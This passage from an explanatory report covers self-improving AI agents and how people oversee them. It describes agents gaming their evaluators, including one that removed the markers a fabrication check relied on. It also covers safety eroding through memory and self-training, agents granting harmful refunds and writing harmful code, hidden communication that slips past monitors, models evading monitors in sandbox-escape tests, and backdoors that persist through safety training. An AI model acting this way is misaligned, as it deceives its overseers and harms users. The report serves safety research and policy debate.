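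One rewrite changed how the agent's own work was scored. In one task, a single failed test case crashed the scoring program for all the others, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. But the repair was probably in the agent's interest, since a crash would have denied it credit for cases it had solved. The episode doesn't show what the agent would do if an honest repair lowered its score.

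In the main run of AIDE², a human-designed agent did all the rewriting. The agents it produced did not edit themselves, although Srikanth and colleagues call AIDE² recursive. In a later test, the researchers let one of those agents do the rewriting instead and compared it with the human-designed agent, using three runs for each. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, so there is no sign that the improved agent was better at improving agents.

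### Losing safe behavior while improving at tasks

With reward hacking, a system only appears to improve. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that do get better at their tasks but become less safe. It calls this "misevolution" and tests for it in four parts of an agent: its weights, memory, tools and workflow.

To test changes to the weights, the researchers used models that had trained on tasks of their own making. In one method, Absolute Zero, a model invents programming problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Safety fell in every model they tested after training on self-generated data. For two models with 7 billion weights, the researchers measured safety every 10 steps over 200 steps of training. It declined gradually, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful.

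In another experiment, an agent that operates a computer chose its own training tasks based on its recent failures. After training, it carried out some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

Extra safety training helped only a little. In one Absolute Zero model, it raised the share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training. The results also don't show whether self-training harms safety more than other training does. Gong and colleagues note that ordinary fine-tuning on seemingly harmless examples can weaken safe behavior too. A fair test would compare self-training with the same amount of training on problems written by people. Several of the models were base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, so their results are weaker evidence about finished products.

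The clearest before-and-after figures come from experiments on memory and workflow, which left the model's weights unchanged. Shao and colleagues tested both with RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for harmful programs. As a remedy, they added instructions telling the model to treat past experience as a reference and make its own decision when using memory, and to pay attention to safety when combining answers in the workflow.

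| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful programs produced | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful programs produced | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

In the memory experiment, an agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on SWE-bench Verified and wrote down strategies that had worked. The researchers then put these strategies in its prompt and gave it the harmful requests. The agent refused far less often, even though the strategies concerned ordinary bug fixing. For about a quarter of the requests, it didn't refuse but failed to write the harmful program. Replacing the strategies with an equally long text unrelated to past successes would show how much of the effect comes from the strategies rather than from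 a longer prompt.

In the workflow optimisation experiment, an automatic search was used to improve how an agent running on Qwen2.5-72B wrote short programs. The best workflow had the model answer three times, then called it again to choose or combine the answers. Shao and colleagues found that this last step tended to favour more detailed answers, which were often more harmful when the request was harmful.

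Simple arithmetic helps to explain the size of the drop. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time, and its three attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses all three times is

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

That is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Three attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so the calculation overstates the effect of repetition. It still shows how a workflow can become less safe without containing any unsafe instruction. If the last step selects any program over a refusal, each extra attempt is another chance for the model to comply.

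### Refunds, gunshot wounds and borrowed tools

Memory can also lead an agent to repeat whatever earned good feedback before. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a set of past actions with the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and advice to breathe deeply had earned good feedback, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same advice to the next patient, who had a gunshot wound.

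Leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, chose actions against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of these cases. Without the memories, none of the seven models did so in any of them. Telling the models to treat the memories only as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The researchers wrote the memories themselves, so the rates measure how easily misleading experience can influence a model, not how often agents collect such experience in normal use.

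They also ran a simulation in which a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 conversations, and tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behavior stayed about the same until the 60th conversation, then suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it then associated refunds with good ratings. Regular tests might reveal the gradual decline from self-training, but an agent with a memory can change between tests after a single misleading success.

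The tool experiments are weaker evidence about self-modification. In each of 25 cases, an agent received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task with a security risk. For example, it might write a tool to unpack archive files, then be asked to unpack an archive that could place files outside the intended folder. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, sometimes because the tool was flawed and sometimes because they used a sound tool carelessly. Because the experiment has no baseline, the results don't show that reusing tools made the agents less safe. An agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might make the same mistake.

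Shao and colleagues also hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.3% of the 371 samples. When the prompt asked it to check whether a project was safe, its refusal rate rose to 69.0%. This shows that much of the problem was that the model hadn't checked, although it still missed almost a third of the cases when asked to. The experiment tests how well a model detects malicious code on one occasion, so it doesn't show whether a model's safety declines as it changes.

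Many of the models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The runs were also short. A self-modifying system in use for a year would collect far more experience, which could include corrections as well as mistakes, so these experiments don't show whether safety would keep falling, level off or recover.

### How to measure safety over many updates

*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* takes up this question of what happens over many updates. It is a survey that proposes definitions and tests, and Gong and colleagues ran no experiments of their own. They describe six ways in which a self-improving system can become less safe:

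| Risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Intent drift | A research agent starts to prefer publishable findings to careful replication |
| Accumulating errors | An agent bases a reusable skill on an inaccurate summary |
| Contaminated experience | An agent remembers a permission that nobody gave, and acts on it |
| Eroding safety properties | A model becomes more capable but refuses fewer harmful requests |
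| Changing or biased evaluation | Designers revise a judge using outputs it selected earlier, which reinforces its blind spots |
| Inherited risk | A model picks up a trait from another model's output, although the text doesn't mention it |

These changes can occur in five places: the agent's stored memory, skills and tools; the model's weights; the evaluation and the experience the system learns from; the hardware or physical platform; and the procedure that produces updates, including interactions with other systems that adapt. The four parts that Shao and colleagues tested all belong to the first two. The other three are harder to study, partly because the test may change along with the system.

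For this reason, Gong and colleagues recommend keeping one set of tests and one judge fixed for comparison. If *r*(*S*) is the rate at which a system *S* does something harmful on those tests, the change after update *t* is

Δ*r* = *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁) − *r*(*S*ₜ)

A positive value means the new version is less safe on those tests, but the update may not be the cause, because the system may also have received different tasks. A stronger experiment runs two identical copies on the same tasks and lets only one update its memory or weights. The difference between the copies then measures the effect of updating.

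Another calculation separates unsafe proposals from unsafe selection. Suppose a model proposes three edits, and the resulting agents do something harmful in 5%, 10% and 30% of tests. The average is 15%. If the system always keeps the third agent because it completes the most tasks, selection has added 15 percentage points of risk. In general, this addition is

Σ *p*ₖ*r*ₖ − Σ *q*ₖ*r*ₖ

where *r*ₖ is the risk of candidate *k*, *q*ₖ is its share of the proposals, and *p*ₖ is its share after selection. A result near zero would mean that the evaluator isn't favoring dangerous edits, so any increase in risk must come from the proposals or elsewhere. To calculate it, researchers have to keep and test the rejected candidates as well as the winners.

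Gong and colleagues also propose a way to test whether a bad lesson persists. Researchers give a system one misleading experience, let it continue to update, then delete the original record and test the system again. If it still behaves unsafely, the lesson has probably spread into something else, such as a skill the system wrote after reading the record. This test would show whether deleting the refund conversation restores the customer-service agent's earlier behavior.

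There is still little evidence about long series of mixed updates. According to Gong and colleagues, one relevant paper, *Despite Instructions* (Dineen and colleagues, 2026), found that repeated feedback on tasks could lead agents with fixed weights to develop hidden ways of communicating. The agents could leak confidential information even though their instructions prohibited it and a monitor read their messages. Gong and colleagues list the combined effect of different kinds of update as an open problem, because a new tool and a broader permission may each pass a safety test alone but be dangerous together.

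### Models that reason about how training will change them

In the experiments so far, safety declined without any sign that a system intended to influence its own development. Omohundro predicted that sufficiently advanced systems would also try to protect their goals from change, and some models may already do something similar.

According to *training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, there is evidence that models sometimes change their behavior because of how it will affect later versions of the model. In some cases, they describe those versions as their future selves. This reasoning could protect good goals or bad ones, depending on what the model is trying to preserve.

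Suppose a model in training believes that one answer is right but that the scoring program expects another. An honest answer would score badly, and training on that score could make the model less honest. The model might therefore give the expected answer to protect its honesty.

Such a plan could backfire, because a high score would also reward the model for giving an answer it believed was wrong. Someone who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether the model gave it to protect its honesty or just to get a high score.

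A model's written reasoning doesn't always reveal which thoughts affect its actions. The LessWrong post distinguishes between knowing what an action will lead to and giving that knowledge weight when choosing. A model could write at length about its future versions and then ignore them when it chooses, or it could mention them only once and still base its choice on them. To find out whether the knowledge affects the model's choices, researchers would have to change what it believes about training and see whether it chooses differently.

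Even a model's beliefs about its situation can be hard to determine. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how a task is being scored or tested. By the end of one period of reinforcement learning, this reasoning had become so elaborate in some scenarios that OpenAI struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also recognise a test but misunderstand it. For example, it may realise that researchers are testing its alignment but wrongly assume that they will reward it for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

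## Human oversight of systems that modify themselves

Oversight means that people can see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. Self-modification could weaken oversight even if no system tries to escape control, because people would have more changes to track. Anthropic mentions this risk in its filing to sell shares to the public, warning that as Claude speeds up the company's work, people may no longer be able to follow or control some of the processes involved (reported in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*).

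The argument for concern combines several claims. They don't depend on one another, and some apply more to code than to weights.

### Too many changes to review

The research systems don't yet produce changes faster than people can review them, though some argue that self-modifying systems may. One person could read all the edits made by the Darwin Gödel Machine, which went through 80 rounds in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day, and all seven rewrites that AIDE² kept in eight days.

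Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and ABC News reports that Claude now leads 26% of the company's model research and development. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. Yang and colleagues argue that human evaluation can't keep up with a self-improving model, and want an automatic evaluation layer to take over.

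Reviewers can also read a random sample of the changes, which is likely to reveal recurring flaws but can easily miss rare ones. If they read a tenth of 10,000 changes, they have a 90% chance of missing a single harmful one. If 50 of the changes share a flaw, the chance of missing all 50 is only about 0.5%.

The speed of human review is mainly a problem for systems that rewrite their own code. People don't read weight updates line by line, so oversight of models that update their own weights depends on how quickly people can test each new version.

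### Readable changes with unexpected effects

Modified systems may also become harder to understand. This applies much more to weight updates than to code edits, which leave a readable record of what changed, called a diff.

Even a readable diff may not reveal what a change will do, because much of a scaffold is text that a language model has to interpret. In Hyperagents, an edit to the prompt led one paper-reviewing agent to accept 94% of papers. The system's own notes, which Zhang and colleagues reproduce, attribute this to phrases such as "critical yet fair", an effect that few people reading the edit would have predicted.

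People can read the text used to update a model's weights, but that doesn't always help, because the model can pick up a trait that the text never mentions. Gong and colleagues cite research on this effect, which is called "subliminal learning".

### Approval that expires

Approving one version of a system does not make the next version safe. Suppose each update has a 99.9% chance of preserving some safety property, and the updates are independent. The chance that the property survives 1,000 updates is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Real updates aren't independent, and a later one may repair the damage, but a small risk per update can still add up to a large one over a long series.

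When a system changes its own code, reviewers can often recheck only the changed lines and whatever depends on them. A weight update can affect any behavior, so in principle reviewers need to repeat every test. A formal proof could in theory cover all later versions, but such proofs run into the limits described earlier.

Company oversight procedures may be too slow for systems that modify themselves. Under Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also has 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models it has already analysed. That schedule suits a company that trains a few large models a year, but an agent that updates its memory after every conversation could change thousands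 of times between reports.

### Relying on the evaluator

If people stop reading each change, the evaluator becomes the only real check. This is a problem for both code and weights, but it is worse for weights because someone who doubts a score can't read the change instead. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude from Hyperagents that as such systems grow more powerful, safety depends increasingly on how accurate and robust the evaluation is.

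The people who judge the evaluator may themselves depend on AI. Anthropic expects that once AI can automate research, it might do much of the analysis behind a company's risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence. AI already has a small part in this work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes a useful but not independent review by Claude of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

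Another possible check is to monitor a system while it works. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also found that, when told to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the models increasingly evade monitors that have access only to their actions.

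### Flaws that pass to successors

A flaw can also outlast the version in which it began. For example, an agent might save an unsafe workaround as a skill, and a model might then learn it by training on the agent's work. People can find copied code by searching later versions for the same lines, but a model's weights contain nothing comparable to search for. Gong and colleagues also cite studies in which hidden behaviors, deliberately planted in a model, survived later safety training.

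Several descendants of an agent can share a fault without having inherited it. All the agents in a Darwin Gödel Machine archive run on the same frozen model, which could cause the fault in each of them separately. To tell whether the fault was inherited, researchers need records of where each change came from and have to test the descendants individually.

### What the designers reply

"Darwin Gödel Machine" and "Hyperagents" both acknowledge these risks and note that their systems' archives leave a traceable history. In the Hyperagents experiments, Zhang and colleagues logged every prompt, tool call, output, code diff, failure and test result, and published the logs. These are a better record than most human organisations keep of their decisions, but oversight still requires someone to read them.

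They also suggest using self-improvement to make agents safer. If the evaluator scored agents for transparency or for refusing harmful requests, the search that now finds better coding agents might find safer ones. Experiments support this only in part. Claude agents reduced ten measurable failures in small models, but when the Darwin Gödel Machine was run to stop a model from making up test results, its top-scoring agent removed the markers that the check relied on. The idea seems sound for properties that people can measure well, which are also the properties whose loss they are most likely to notice.

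Zhang and colleagues write that self-modifying systems could evolve "far more rapidly than humans can audit or interpret", and that the safeguards in their experiments may become "increasingly strained or infeasible" as the systems grow more capable.

### What each safeguard protects

**Isolated execution** protects what is outside the experiment. Hyperagents ran its agents in containers (closed-off environments) with a restricted workspace, no general internet access, and limits on time, memory and computing power. A faulty agent could damage its own files but little else. Isolation doesn't make the agent itself safer, and it ends when people put the agent to use. It is also hard to maintain for agents that need real accounts, networks or company code.

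**An evaluator that the system can't edit** prevents the most direct form of cheating, rewriting the score. The system can still change the evidence that the evaluator examines, as in the case of the missing markers, or get worse in ways the evaluator doesn't measure.

Designers may be tempted to let the system change this part too, hoping for faster progress. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar by letting Hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents. The agents started from random choice and repeatedly rediscovered well-known methods of balancing good candidates against untried ones.

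| Rule for choosing parents | Average test score on two tasks |
|---|---|
| Always random | 0.428 |
| Starts random, agents may rewrite it | 0.491 |
| Written by people and fixed | 0.532 |

The differences are not statistically significant, but there is no sign that this safeguard, keeping the rule fixed, has limited the system's performance so far. That may change, since Zhang and colleagues see making selection and evaluation modifiable as a promising direction for future work.

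**Held-out safety tests after every change** can reveal a loss of safe behavior that the main score doesn't measure, but they can easily miss rare failures. An agent that does something harmful in 1% of cases has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. If a search produced 80 such agents, about four would pass all 300. The tests also become less informative with reuse, because a system that keeps only the versions that pass is in effect selecting for those particular tests. People therefore need fresh tests as well as a fixed set for comparing versions.

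Keeping every version of a system, with a record of which version each came from, lets people roll back to an earlier one and can help them find where a problem began. If a flaw appeared somewhere in 1,000 successive versions and has persisted since, testing the middle version shows which half to search, and about ten such tests are enough to find the change that introduced it. This works only if someone notices the flaw and has a test that detects it.

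Restoring an old version is as easy for weights as for code if someone saved a copy. Removing one bad update while keeping the later ones is much harder for weights, because the later training built on the bad update. Rolling back also doesn't retrieve a leaked file or clean the training data that another model has already used. Gong and colleagues describe MemTX, a partial remedy for agents with memories. It separates storing a piece of information from accepting it as true, and records where the information came from and what depends on it.

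Human approval before deployment worked well for AlphaEvolve. Chip designers checked its circuit change before including it in a TPU, and experts confirmed that its FlashAttention code was correct for all inputs. These checks were practical because there were few changes to approve and each had an exact standard of correctness. The new circuit or program had to compute the same thing as the old one.

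There is no such standard for a change to an agent's prompt or a new version of a model. The approver has to judge whether the new behavior is better, usually from test scores. Approval before public release also comes too late to address risks inside the company, where a model may have been writing code and running experiments for months.

Combining safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. If a person and an AI reviewer each miss 10% of harmful changes, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. An AI reviewer built on the same model that wrote the change will probably share some of that model's blind spots, and the combined miss rate will then be closer to 10%.

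### Company thresholds for AI that does AI research

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework that defines when AI's ability to do AI research calls for stronger protection. Companies revise these frameworks often, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026.

| Framework | AI that speeds up research | AI that replaces researchers |
|---|---|---|
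| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High": every researcher gains the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical": a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | "Critical": an AI research scientist better than any human one |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | AI use has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
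| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (July 2026) | AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automated research | AI can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |

The thresholds also have different consequences. OpenAI requires stronger security at its "High" level and commits to halting further development at "Critical" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind calls for tighter security around the weights and, at advanced levels of research ability, a documented safety argument both before large-scale internal use and before public release. Covering internal use matters because self-improvement happens largely before release.

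Anthropic defines a doubling of the pace as two years of progress in one. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, effective computing power grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't count, because it wouldn't necessarily double progress.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise about its thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

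On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

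The argument has some force, but any company in a race could use it to justify continuing. Anthropic still promises to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a model beyond the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Evidence about competitors may be hard to obtain when they keep their best models secret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own and that recursive self-improvement is the core of its business plan.

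On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold for faster progress. Zinner reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. On November 9, Anthropic had released documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

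The two statements are compatible. Deciding early makes sense because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic admits that it has previously failed to notice one in time. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and the filing doesn't name the future models or give the expected speedup.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to measures that address some of the weaknesses described above. It plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, and better internal testing of its defenses against misuse.

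Anthropic requires an outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold. It is unclear whether this requirement already applies if the company as a whole has met the threshold but no current model has.

IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, cites the November 2 filing in reporting that Anthropic doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human supervision. The company was considering a further policy change to keep people in control of that work. On December 2, it still listed the July version as its current policy.

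### What the law requires

GovAI describes company frameworks like these as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their assessments to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates similar duties.

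The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A voluntary code of practice helps companies comply. It treats loss of control as one of those risks, and lists self-improvement and the automation of AI research among the capabilities to consider. However, the Act's preamble suggests that a model used purely for internal processes may fall outside the rules.

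These three laws mainly require companies to disclose and manage risks. None of them caps the pace of progress or requires a government's permission before AI begins designing its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation. He argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers choose to, or are required to, restrain it when they see signs of trouble.

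### A proposal for agreed limits

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

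A limit needs a measure. They suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise and takes little compute, and it has fallen steadily as companies have trained larger models.

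Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning.

The experiments on self-modification support the first objection. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved roughly tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on coding tasks without changing the model's weights, and therefore without changing its perplexity on a given text. A limit on perplexity would miss improvements of this kind. It could also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. Companies that had reached the limit would have good reason to put their effort into such training.

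Perplexity might still be useful as one of several measures. A limit for self-improving systems would also have to be based on tests of the complete agent, including its scaffold and tools, and on how much of the research AI is doing.

### Is the companies' approach enough?

Some prominent researchers think this oversight falls far short. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, said in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, the worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged staff who care about safety to leave those companies. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit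 Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that automating AI research is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity".

Others think the danger is overstated. John Thickstun, the Cornell computer scientist, said in the same ABC News story that the fear rests largely on the idea of a runaway superintelligence, whereas attempts to use models to train better ones had so far produced minor improvements and no creative leaps. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people have many ways to control AI besides reading its code or perfecting its goals. People can audit and monitor it, give it only the access it needs, and build in automatic cut-offs, as engineers do with other dangerous systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a large part of human work.

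Anthropic's assessment is closer to the second group's, but the company has become less confident in it. Its *System Card* (2026) for its September models rates the risk from automated research as low. It also raises the estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain.

Christiano's concern about scores fits the evidence well. Researchers have found reward hacking in nearly every system they have examined for it, and self-modification creates more opportunities for it. Experiments with a few hundred edits to a coding agent can't establish the much larger claim of a takeover within three years, which also depends on the pace of progress and on what much more capable models would do with a chance to escape control. Thickstun's doubt about runaway growth answers only part of the argument for concern.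 People can lose track of a system that improves slowly or not at all, as happened with the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds too freely.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ordinary engineering controls help a great deal, and most of the safeguards described here are of that kind. But those controls work only if someone is willing to stop the work when they fail. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and one other officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose. Outside reviewers may publish their disagreement, but the policy gives them no power to stop a model.
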